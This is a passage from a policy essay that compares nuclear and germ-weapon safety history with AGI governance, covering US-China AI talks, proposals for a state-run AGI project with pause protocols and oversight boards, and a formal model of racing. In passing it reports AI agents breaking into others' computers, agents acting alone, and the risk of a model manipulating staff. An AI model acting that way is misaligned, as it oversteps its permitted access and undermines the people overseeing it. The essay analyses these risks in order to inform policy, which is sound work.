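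The Soviet Union once accepted a human safeguard on an automated nuclear system. According to former Soviet officers, planners in the early 1980s considered a system that would launch missiles automatically if an American attack killed the leadership. They rejected it and built Perimeter, in which sensors look for signs of a nuclear attack but officers in a bunker decide whether to launch. If these accounts are right, Soviet planners gave up some certainty of retaliation to reduce the risk that a machine would start a war by mistake.

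Russia has not publicly matched China's commitments on AI and nuclear weapons. In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents agreed to discuss nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' report on their declaration, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), mentions no Russian promise about AI. Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

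### Agreements between Washington and Beijing

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government was known to be planning otherwise, so the promise probably required them to give up little, and neither can inspect the other's command system to check compliance. The agreement was still useful because officials in both countries could cite this public commitment if someone later proposed automating the decision.

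The United States and China found it harder to sustain talks. They had held an official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls it a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that several Chinese technology and planning agencies took part in a supporting role. It argues that China treated the talks mainly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, while the Americans wanted to manage particular risks.

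More than two years passed before the next official dialogue, as Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, points out. Contact then increased quickly:

- In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new government dialogue.
- In September their negotiators discussed AI alongside trade, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). These were the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office, as Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported beforehand.
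- Later that month the presidents agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.
- On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen.

The channel could be valuable after an accident like the one at Hugging Face. If American AI agents entered a Chinese power company's computers, the Chinese government might mistake the break-in for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it had not ordered such an intrusion. A quick warning might help, especially if it included enough technical detail to stop the agents.

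But as of mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Either government could also refuse to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

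Chinese negotiators appeared to recognise some of these gaps. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, said the November talks could define what counts as a major risk and settle which losses of control governments must report and how quickly. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Comparing tests could raise the same problem as sharing nuclear safety devices, because useful advice may reveal how the technology works.

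The Shenzhen summit produced a broader but vaguer promise. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An operation could meet that standard if a general approved it and software then chose every target. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's account of the meeting mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

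Public reports up to early December do not confirm that the separate November dialogue took place, and there is no known published agreement from it. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* said both sides had confirmed the dialogue for 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen was not a substitute for detailed work by specialists.

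The talks also depend on a difficult trade relationship. Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who leads trade negotiations, chaired the September round. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened restrictions on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Drexel and Kelley had recommended monitoring Chinese laboratories and restricting chips to limit the most dangerous Chinese systems. The restrictions may slow dangerous work, but they also give Beijing reason to suspect that American safety proposals are meant to hold China back.

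Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that support from the two leaders would by itself create "a channel rather than a process". Governments also need agencies that can test models, define thresholds and make sure someone acts on the results. China's safety association does not yet clearly do this work, and the American government has relied heavily on voluntary cooperation from companies.

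### China's power to stop a model

China has shown more foresight about AI than it did before the 2004 SARS accident. Infections in Singapore and Taiwan had already shown that SARS could escape from laboratories, yet the Beijing institute still moved virus without making sure it was dead. Official AI guidance, by contrast, warned of losing control before any serious accident of that kind was publicly known in China. The best-documented break-ins of 2026 came from American companies, but this does not necessarily contradict Drexel and Kelley, because those companies had some of the world's most capable agents and chose to disclose what happened. A Chinese company might have had a similar accident without the public learning of it.

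China has halted work for safety mostly after accidents, as when it shut the Beijing institute and ended vaccine production at the Lanzhou factory. It has also delayed the release of chatbots, mainly to control what they might say. The same regulators could hold back a model because it was likely to escape human control, but there is no public case of them doing so.

China's regulators are independent of the companies they oversee, so they can impose real delays on civilian AI. But they answer to the Communist Party, which also sets the goal of rapid AI development, and journalists and courts cannot freely challenge their decisions. No outside body is known to have the power to stop a PLA project.

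There is little evidence that lessons from Chinese laboratories have reached AI policy. No known public document connects the biosecurity law to the AI framework. Both divide risks into grades, but so do regulators in many fields. Influence from abroad is clearer. Singer and colleagues trace the China AI Safety and Development Association to Chinese scientists' own worries about AI, to international meetings on the subject, and to the safety institutes that Britain and the United States had already founded.

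## Whether a state-run AGI project would be safer

The US government has built nuclear and biological weapons itself, but it leaves advanced AI mostly to private companies. If it built AGI too, the same officials would be responsible for developing the system and preventing accidents. Supporters of a state-run project think it would bring the discipline of weapons programmes to a technology that startups now control, while opponents expect the harm from haste and secrecy to outweigh any benefit.

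### Calls for a government project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argued that officials would act once AI did something frightening, such as hacking critical systems by itself. He expected a sudden change like the one in March 2020, when the country shut down within weeks of officials dismissing COVID-19. He predicted that a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and that the leading companies would agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts.

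Aschenbrenner thought the companies might work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, so the government would not necessarily own them. This makes his prediction of a government project hard to test, because supporters could count a large enough defence contract as one.

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, made an AGI programme the first of its key recommendations. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), approved by all twelve members, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The report suggested multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and recommended that the Pentagon give AI equipment its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. Neither step concerns safety. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for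 Reuters that the commission stressed partnerships with private companies but offered no specific investment strategy. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told them that China was "racing towards AGI".

Others want state control for a different reason. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) objects to oligarchs controlling what he considers a weapon of mass destruction. A government that took over AI companies to restrain their owners could accept long delays more easily than one that did so to beat China.

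### What security agencies could add

Protection against theft is the best argument for involving the state. A rival that copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training, gets the finished product without developing it. Aschenbrenner proposes vetting researchers, monitoring them constantly and having them work in rooms built for classified information. Under his plan, the government would also guard the data centres.

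Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* expresses more doubt that merging the companies would improve security. A single project would have more resources and fewer systems to defend, but it might also provoke larger attacks earlier. The government could instead help several companies protect their models, so the risk of theft is a better argument for state assistance than for state control. Vetting also has limits. The FBI concluded that a vetted Army scientist sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

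Aschenbrenner also thinks that no CEO should command something as powerful as an army. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long limited how American governments use force, whereas companies' special governance arrangements have little history. This is a serious argument about who should control AGI, but it is less relevant to accidents, because a president could lawfully order the use of a system that did not do what its operators intended.

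A single project would also end the race between American companies. Its leaders could set limits beyond which development must stop, without worrying that a less careful American competitor would ignore them. Companies lacked that assurance when they paused training in 2026. A law that applied to every developer could provide it, but Aschenbrenner doubts that regulators could keep up if AI began improving rapidly. He is not confident that a government project would be competent either. He recalls that the early uranium programme gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000, and that American officials ignored a British report on the bomb for months.

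### Racing, secrecy and fewer critics

If a government founds a project to win a race, its managers will tend to see safety work as a delay. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing sacrifices some safety for a competitive advantage and makes opponents more likely to race too. If so, the United States could, by racing, create the competition it cites as its reason for hurrying.

Max Tegmark, the physicist who helped propose the "Compton constant", responded to the commission in 2024 by calling an AGI race a "suicide race". He argued that nobody knows how to control such a system, so the country that built it first would lose along with everyone else. The strength of his argument depends on how difficult alignment is, which experts disagree about. Winning may bring a large advantage, but only if developers can make AGI fairly safe.

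Even leaders who recognised the danger might keep racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. A race can also outlast its original purpose. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, writes that if he had joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler, he would have wanted to quit once Germany was no longer likely to build a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat did leave Los Alamos for that reason in late 1944, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

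Outsiders could not test a secret model, which would exclude some of the people who found problems in 2026, such as the Amazon researchers who tested Fable 5 and the government auditors who tested public chatbots. Aschenbrenner also expects the project's researchers to have less freedom to leave. In Soviet germ laboratories, secrecy kept staff from learning about other institutes' accidents. Aschenbrenner notes that the United States hid the Manhattan Project from Congress and even the vice president, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials of an AGI project.

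State control would also create a conflict of interest like the one at the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Commerce Department could restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026 partly because it was not responsible for building them. Officials would have much more reason to hesitate before halting their own government's most important project.

Commercial pressure would probably remain as well. The historian Adam Tooze cites an estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion (in 1990s dollars) on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of it went to private contractors, who tried hard to keep the government alarmed so that the money would continue.

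### Is such a project inevitable?

After AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the administration left AI development with the companies. Aschenbrenner, who calls a government project inevitable, had expected such an event to help trigger one. His prediction still has until 2028 to come true, and a worse incident might change officials' minds, but their response to the July attack shows that they can respond to an alarming event without starting a government project.

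The Manhattan Project also began under different conditions from today's AI projects. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the US government started and oversaw the bomb project and understood the science. With AI, companies already employ most of the experts and own most of the computers. Tooze adds that the Trump administration opposes the kind of state-funded research the Manhattan Project represents, even though the White House has compared its Genesis Mission to that project.

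A takeover would raise legal problems too. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and compel companies to accept defence contracts. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests that a president could use it to reserve so much computing power that nobody else could train the most advanced models. She notes that lawyers dispute this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

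Governments have options besides a race between companies or one run by the state, including not building AGI yet, or at all. In late November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, urged the industry to question the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) proposes a less drastic alternative in which development would stay private, but companies would use at least 75 percent of their computing power to serve customers and researchers instead of improving their own models. Neither plan has become policy.

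### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should build AGI. She asks how it could reduce the danger if it did, drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Her paper announces four priorities but sets out only three:

- keep assessing whether the project is on track to solve alignment;
- keep the option of abandoning rapid development if the evidence suggests that it can't be done safely;
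- plan from the start for what will happen once AGI exists.

The paper then proposes seven safety features. The table lists the precedents it gives and whether they come from weapons programmes.

| Feature | What it would involve | Main precedents | From a weapons programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular reports, urgent warnings and a process for handling dissent | A network for urgent intelligence; dissent processes at the nuclear regulator and the Department of Energy | Partly, since the Department of Energy runs the weapons laboratories |
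| Pause protocols | Risk limits, emergency stops and checkpoints | Airline crews, Toyota factories, reactor licensing | No |
| Board oversight | Technical experts with legal power to stop training | The 1945 Interim Committee; the board that oversees nuclear weapons facilities | Yes, but neither had power to stop work |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team to check safety practices and another to estimate risk | Federal inspectors general | Not specifically |
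| Geopolitics division | Tracking rivals and planning for crises | The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment; the Cold War plan for nuclear war | Yes, but mostly for military planning |
| Verification project | Methods for checking compliance with an AI treaty | A 1988 US-Soviet experiment in monitoring nuclear tests | Yes |
| Automated research plan | Limits on AI systems that do AI research | None from an older technology | No |

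Some of the precedents worked well. In its first year, the CRITIC intelligence network cut the time critical information took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But it helped officials learn about foreign threats, whereas an AGI project would need staff to report problems that embarrassed their own managers. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore recommends something like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's dissent process, in which a three-person panel reviews a technical objection. A representative could present the objection to keep the person who raised it anonymous.

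Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give technical experts on the proposed board a vote on whether the project may train a larger model or use a new one internally. The Interim Committee never had such a power. A panel of four physicists advised it on using the atomic bomb, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has comparable power, but only over civilian reactors.

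Under the pause protocols, any member of the technical staff could immediately halt a training run through a designated contact. The contact would avoid interacting with the model, in case it could manipulate them. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision. A spy could abuse this system to slow the project down. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause, but worries that approval could take too long if a dangerous system improved itself within hours.

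At each major checkpoint, developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its next use. A supermajority of the board would have to accept it. But Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's. Under her rules, the project would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time.

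The main obstacle to adopting the features is that a government that started the project to beat China would have to accept that its own rules could stop it from doing so. The geopolitics division might help by checking whether China was close to AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the division separate from the teams building AGI, so that those teams could not exaggerate Chinese progress to justify moving faster. She notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress for the project's haste.

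### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of why careful developers might take large risks. Suppose two teams are racing to build the first AGI and each knows how capable the other is. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1, which is also the chance that its system avoids disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the higher score builds AGI first.

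Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins safely, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Let *d* be the leader's advantage in capability, and suppose the leader chooses safety level *s*. The follower can overtake only by reducing its own safety to slightly below *s* − *d*. It would then win, and the expected value of winning would be about *s* − *d*. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds safely with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the follower. The follower therefore overtakes if

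*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*

which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The most safety the leader can afford without losing its lead is therefore

*s* = *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same result without writing out the inequality. They explain that at this level the follower's gain from winning no longer compensates for the extra risk.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of at most 0.4 without giving the follower a reason to overtake, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower could overtake with a level just under 0.4. The follower's expected payoff would be about 0.4 from overtaking, but only 0.3 from staying behind. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's maximum falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent, although neither team wants a disaster in any of these cases.

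More information can make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues' model can be applied to two teams with maximum enmity, whose capabilities could fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The risk of disaster is 50 percent if neither team knows either capability, and about 67 percent if both teams know both. The risk is lower without this information because a team can't cut its safety to exactly the level needed to win. But the researchers warn that secrecy can also make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

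### What the model leaves out

Nobody can measure enmity or a lead on the model's scales, so its percentages are not forecasts. The model helps show which changes would make a race more or less dangerous, but even those results depend on several simplifications.

The model treats all safety work as a cost, but some of it also makes AI more useful. Customers want an agent that follows instructions and uses only the systems it has permission to use, so research that makes agents do this reliably may help a company compete. Other measures, such as long tests and pauses, mainly slow the company down.

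To see why this matters, suppose each unit of safety reduces a team's score by *k* instead of by 1. The leader can then maintain a safety level of *s* = *d*/(*ke*), up to a maximum of 1. With the earlier lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, halving *k* from 1 to 0.5 doubles that level from 0.4 to 0.8. If safety work improved performance enough to offset the slowdown it causes, safety and speed would no longer conflict.

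The teams also choose their safety level only once, so they cannot adjust it after a minor accident or an alarming test. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead models development as a series of rounds, in which taking precautions uses resources and slows developers down. It separates races that will end soon from those that will take many rounds, which matters for AGI because a government that expects a long race has more time to negotiate or recover from a delay.

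*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the original model treats a disaster as equally bad for every team. A smaller accident might hurt mainly the country that caused it, which would give that country more reason to be careful. The model also assumes everyone knows how dangerous each choice is. If leaders underestimate the danger, they may take even fewer precautions than the race alone would lead them to take.

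The model also leaves out politics inside each team. It assumes that the leader will choose as much safety as its lead allows, but real managers might use a large lead to gain more military power instead. The US Navy made a similar choice with its W88 warhead, when it put range and firepower ahead of a safer explosive.

### Designs that would change the race

A merger of Western companies could reduce risk by leaving fewer competitors. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 0.5, the formula for teams that know one another's capabilities gives a risk of about 67 percent with five teams and 42 percent with two. The benefit could be smaller in practice, since American companies may fear one another less than they fear a Chinese project. Pooling their staff and computers might also increase the lead over China, although a badly managed merger could reduce it. Better security would protect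 the lead from theft, but a lead makes the project safer only if its managers use some of it for testing and delays.

The project's stated purpose would affect enmity. If the United States is ahead, China's enmity matters in the calculation, because China decides whether to take extra risks to overtake it. An American promise to dominate the world with AGI would make Chinese leaders more afraid of losing, and so would reduce the precautions the United States could take without being overtaken.

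Aschenbrenner proposes offering other countries a share of superintelligence's peaceful benefits and promising not to use it offensively against them. This should reduce hostility, but his plan also calls for winning the race against authoritarian powers and, if necessary, enforcing limits on other countries' projects. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to plan to use its advantage non-violently and in a way that lets adversaries keep their sovereignty, but admits this may be impossible.

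The project could make safety easier to achieve by funding better testing methods and research into making models more controllable. Its safety would also depend on which agency ran it. The National Nuclear Security Administration has long experience of preventing weapons accidents, but a government in a hurry might prefer the Pentagon, which emphasizes speed.

A treaty could do more than any of these changes. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the expected outcome of an unrestricted race is worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the follower. If both agreed to maintain full safety, the leader would still win, but these values would rise to 1 and 0.5. However, if the leader kept its promise, the follower could cheat by reducing its safety to just under 0.8 and expect almost 0.8 instead of 0.5, so the agreement would need reliable verification. It would also be harder to reach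 if enmity were at its maximum, because the follower would then gain nothing from the leader's safe victory.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes developing verification methods at a national laboratory such as Sandia, outside the secret part of the AGI project, so that foreign scientists could take part. One possibility is a chip that blocks banned calculations. She cites a RAND study that found such controls were possible in principle but might take several years to develop and deploy. If the government waited for a crisis before starting this work, it could find that both countries wanted to stop but neither could check that the other had done so.

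## What the cases share and whether they predict conduct on AI

A government running its own AGI project could fund better tests, accept delays and prepare for a treaty. The race model shows only that it would have reasons not to. How governments acted in eight earlier cases is better evidence of what this one would choose.

### The eight cases compared

| Case | Did anyone identify the hazard before an accident? | Did the state accept cost or delay? | Could an independent reviewer stop the work? | Did the practice carry over to another technology? |
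|---|---|---|---|---|
| American biological weapons | Partly: workers fell ill first, but advisers foresaw the weapons' spread | Yes: two decades of containment, then a whole arsenal | No | Yes: civilian laboratories and NASA |
| Soviet biological weapons | Yes, before the accidents of the 1970s | Some: a remote test site, but also an anthrax plant in a city | No | No sign of it |
| American pathogen research | Yes, mainly scientists outside the funding offices | Yes, but after lesser accidents and a pandemic | Partly: the CDC can suspend a laboratory, but the new review body only advises | Little sign of it beyond biology |
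| Nuclear tests | Yes for ignition; officials also knew of fallout but neglected it | Little before Castle Bravo | No | Only as vocabulary in AI research |
| Nuclear warheads | Yes, by 1959 | Much money, little military capability | No: a second agency could only object | Yes: fault trees for airliners and reactors |
| American military AI | Partly: rules came early, but after the Patriot deaths | Little | No | Yes: nuclear specialists test AI models |
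| Washington and the 2026 incidents | Yes for cyberattacks, much less for agents acting alone | Yes, but companies bore most of it | Partly: the Commerce Department did, but it answers to the president | Yes: a method from export control |
| China and Russia | Yes in Chinese AI guidance, but not at the Beijing SARS laboratory | China mostly after accidents; little public evidence on Russia | Chinese civilian regulators can; no known body can stop either army | Little evidence |

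In half of the cases, a practice clearly spread to another technology, which is surprising given how secret most of these programmes were. Most of the practices that spread were equipment and methods, such as sealed cabinets, fault trees and licence letters. Limits on acceptable risk and the power to stop work rarely spread with them.

Two of the cases, and much of a third, concern AI itself, so they show directly how governments have treated it. But they cover only a few years, and no AI accident in them is known to have caused mass deaths. The older cases are still the best guide to how governments behave over decades or after a serious disaster.

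### When precaution came early

Specialists usually acted earliest on hazards they could measure or calculate, such as atmospheric ignition and the airborne droplets at Detrick. But good analysis did not guarantee action, as the long delay over the SRAM-A missile shows.

Governments also took more care when their own personnel were in danger. The US military protected Detrick's workers far better than the residents of San Francisco, and after Castle Bravo it evacuated American servicemen before the people of Rongelap. The anthrax plant at Sverdlovsk does not fit this pattern, because thousands of people lived in the army compound and the base next to it.

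The most consistent condition for adopting a precaution is that it takes away little military capability. Nixon could do without germ weapons, and the Pentagon could do without airborne alert, because each had a substitute. The Navy would not accept a small loss of range or firepower for a safer explosive. The Soviet Union is the main exception, since it also had a nuclear deterrent but expanded its germ programme.

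Coded locks on nuclear weapons are a smaller exception. Kennedy ordered them quickly despite commanders' worries, perhaps because they gave the president more control. The Pentagon made a similar choice in 2026, when it gave up Claude rather than accept the supplier's limits.

Independent reviewers played little part in the earliest precautions. No outsider made Los Alamos study whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, or made the Army buy safety cabinets. Reviewers mattered more for stopping work already under way, as when the CDC suspended the Army's laboratory in 2019. Congress had created that power only after the 2001 anthrax letters.

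Patterns like these could appear by chance in eight overlapping cases, and only new cases can test them. If the patterns hold, a government would be slow to restrain military AI, because the dangers are hard to calculate and officials see great value in it. Danger to its own troops is the condition most likely to lead a government to take precautions early.

### MIRI's search for precedents

In 2013 MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick how well policy-makers had handled events resembling the invention of AGI. Together they chose six features that would make a historical case a useful comparison:

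- the threat may arrive at a somewhat unpredictable time;
- the world has very little experience with it;
- a good outcome may require difficult global coordination;
- adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance;
- policy-makers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem;
- failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

Sinick found climate change a weak match, mainly because most of the harm would fall on poor people in poor countries rather than on the officials making decisions. He also set aside geomagnetic storms, eruptions from the Sun that can damage satellites and power grids. The highest estimate of their cost was $30 billion a year, or $1.5 trillion over 50 years, while the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans alone about $13 trillion. Eradicating smallpox took impressive global cooperation, but people had known about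 the disease for millennia.

The financial crisis was the most informative of the cases Sinick studied. It hurt a very broad range of people, including many in power, yet those in power failed to foresee and prevent it. Sinick blamed overconfidence and the neglect of unlikely but severe outcomes. Senior officials had ignored warnings from the regulator Brooksley Born, for example. Some risks also fell outside every agency's responsibilities, so each agency could leave them to somebody else. He called the crisis a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would handle AI well.

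He looked more briefly at three other subjects. Experts disagreed too much about cyberwarfare for him to judge it quickly. Leaders made many poor decisions in the Cuban missile crisis, though even a 1 percent chance of nuclear war would have given them strong personal reasons to be careful. Governments may have acted surprisingly fast against chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

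These findings are weak evidence, as MIRI acknowledged. Sinick's account of the financial crisis relied on one book, by Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. Nuclear proliferation, genetic engineering and pandemics were on a list of cases to study later. The criteria also leave out whether anyone profits from the hazard, which matters a lot for AI.

The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere resembles AGI more closely than the financial crisis does by most of the six criteria. Nobody had experience with atomic bombs, and the people in charge would have died with everyone else. The physicists handled the danger well, but a few of them could check it with pencil and paper, and no company stood to lose money if they found a problem.

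### The argument from COVID-19

Nate Soares of MIRI drew a much stronger conclusion from biology. Posting as So8res (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, he recalled advising people after the pandemic began to treat biological risk as a practice run for AI. His argument runs as follows:

1. COVID-19 was a warning shot that cost trillions of dollars and, by his count, tens of millions of lives. It should have led governments to ban gain-of-function research, or to do whatever biosecurity experts thought would work better.
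2. This was far easier than restraining AI. Governments often pay for the research themselves and few people profit from it, whereas huge economic interests favour rushing ahead with AI, and the case for expecting an AI catastrophe is more abstract.
3. Governments did almost nothing, despite serious efforts to persuade them.
4. They will therefore probably fail on AI as well, even after a warning shot.

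Whether COVID-19 was a warning about laboratories depends on its disputed origin. Fabian Schimpf, a commenter on the post, noted that officials who believed the virus came from animals had no reason to treat it as such a warning. Rob Bensinger replied that governments had also neglected vaccine development, which helps against a virus from any source. His reply makes the disputed origin much less important. Bensinger also thought officials would find the step from an early AI accident to the danger of superintelligence harder than the step from a possible laboratory leak to a proven one. The American response in 2026 gives this view some support, since officials concentrated on criminals who misuse AI and did much less about AI agents that act alone.

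Soares is right that restricting virus research means giving up much less than restricting AI. But AI also gets more attention from powerful officials. The commenter LawrenceC argued that the US government treats AI as a matter of national security and already has suitable tools, including sanctions on China. Another commenter, jacob_cannell, replied that when Szilárd finally got Western governments to listen to him about the atomic bomb, they built it as fast as they could. The 2024 congressional commission fits this pattern, since it responded to the prospect of AGI by recommending a race for it. Attention from security officials therefore makes governments more likely to act, but not necessarily with caution.

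The claim that governments did almost nothing was nearly true in 2022, at least for laboratory research. Vaniver, who defended Soares in the comments, pointed to a 2021 Senate bill that would have made the 2014 funding pause permanent but had apparently stalled. Since then the United States has suspended funding for the most dangerous experiments and, in July 2026, banned it. Another commenter, Roko, had expected significant action if someone found strong technical evidence of a laboratory origin, but the government acted without such evidence. Soares can still point out that the ban is national, does not restrict most private research and came years late. More than five years passed between the start of the pandemic and the 2025 suspension, longer than the time between ChatGPT's release and the attack on Hugging Face.

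The inference from an easy task to a hard one drew the most criticism. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said the only viable objection he had heard was that governments are large and inconsistent, so they can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one, and that COVID-19 is a single example. He still tentatively put the chance that governments would behave sensibly on AGI at only about 10 percent. A commenter called Mau gave the slow spread of nuclear weapons as an example of governments doing better at a harder task. LawrenceC agreed that the task was probably harder, but noted that both superpowers wanted to stop the spread and could coerce smaller states.

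Vaniver answered that failure at something that seems easy is still evidence that people will fail at something that seems hard. Mau accepted this, but thought it a much weaker claim than that policy probably can't succeed.

A calculation shows why they could both be right. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a government is generally competent at handling catastrophic risks. If competent governments fail to restrict dangerous virus research 40 percent of the time, and incompetent ones 80 percent, then one failure lowers the chance that the government is generally competent to about 18 percent. But if each field has its own politics, the failure rates may be closer, say 60 and 70 percent, and the chance falls only to about 27 percent. In either case, the American ban offsets part of the drop.

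Another reply is that the pandemic revealed strong caution towards new technology, including vaccines. Similar opposition has held back nuclear power and genetic engineering, so it could slow AI too. Pessimists answer that this describes a failure too flatteringly, because well-aimed caution would have made dangerous virus research one of its main targets. They have the better argument about whether the opposition shows good judgement, since people do not reliably fear the most dangerous technologies. But poorly aimed opposition could still slow AI.

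Soares had anticipated the objection that AI might need only modest government action. Mau suggested that this might be true because a few countries control essential steps in making advanced chips, so their governments could influence AI development everywhere. Soares had also anticipated the objection that sensible advisers would become more senior with time, but doubted that these advisers would have much real influence and asked why they should be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

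Two commenters, Rohin Shah and evhub, disagreed with him and expected a warning shot to influence AI companies rather than governments. The companies' own pauses in 2026 partly support them. But Thomas Larsen had predicted that a warning shot would lead OpenAI to move most of its resources to alignment research. OpenAI's known response, a series of pauses and a shelved model, was much smaller.

### What the nuclear and treaty analogies can support

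In a comment on Soares's post, Kaj Sotala recalled a finding by the risk analyst Anders Sandberg that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". The examples included chemical weapons, CFCs and human cloning. The American germ weapons programme fits this rule well, but the rule suggests that a ban on AI is unlikely.

Scholars who compare AI with nuclear technology mostly want to improve policy rather than forecast it. Hatz identifies several uses of the comparison that don't require the two technologies to be very similar. It helps people avoid policies that would fail, provides concepts such as deterrence, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. Even a failed proposal like the Baruch Plan can make that discussion easier.

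Some of the studies Hatz reviews still contain predictions. Toby Ord argues from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that rivals would stay close behind a secret AI project, leaving little time for safety work at the end. Zaidi and Dafoe find that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously discussed ideas that would normally have seemed naive, which suggests that a large enough shock can briefly widen the choices governments will consider. Hatz finds more optimism in studies of domestic safety rules, but these draw on industries with outside regulators, such as nuclear power and aviation, so they are a poor guide to a secret military project. She also warns that AI may change so fast that the most relevant comparison becomes outdated before researchers can publish it.

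Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. A warhead does its damage when a leader launches it, whereas an AI model can do harm long after a company releases it, when other people misuse it. Nuclear history is therefore weak evidence of how a government would manage products that millions of people already use. The analogy can also influence the behaviour it is supposed to explain. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Officials who think of AI this way may copy the urgency of the 1940s more readily than the safety work that followed.

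Treaties provide a different test. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied five international arrangements and found a serious problem with compliance or cooperation in each:

| Arrangement | What it can do | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Inspect nuclear sites and report to the UN Security Council | Iran hid nuclear work until an opposition group exposed it in 2002 |
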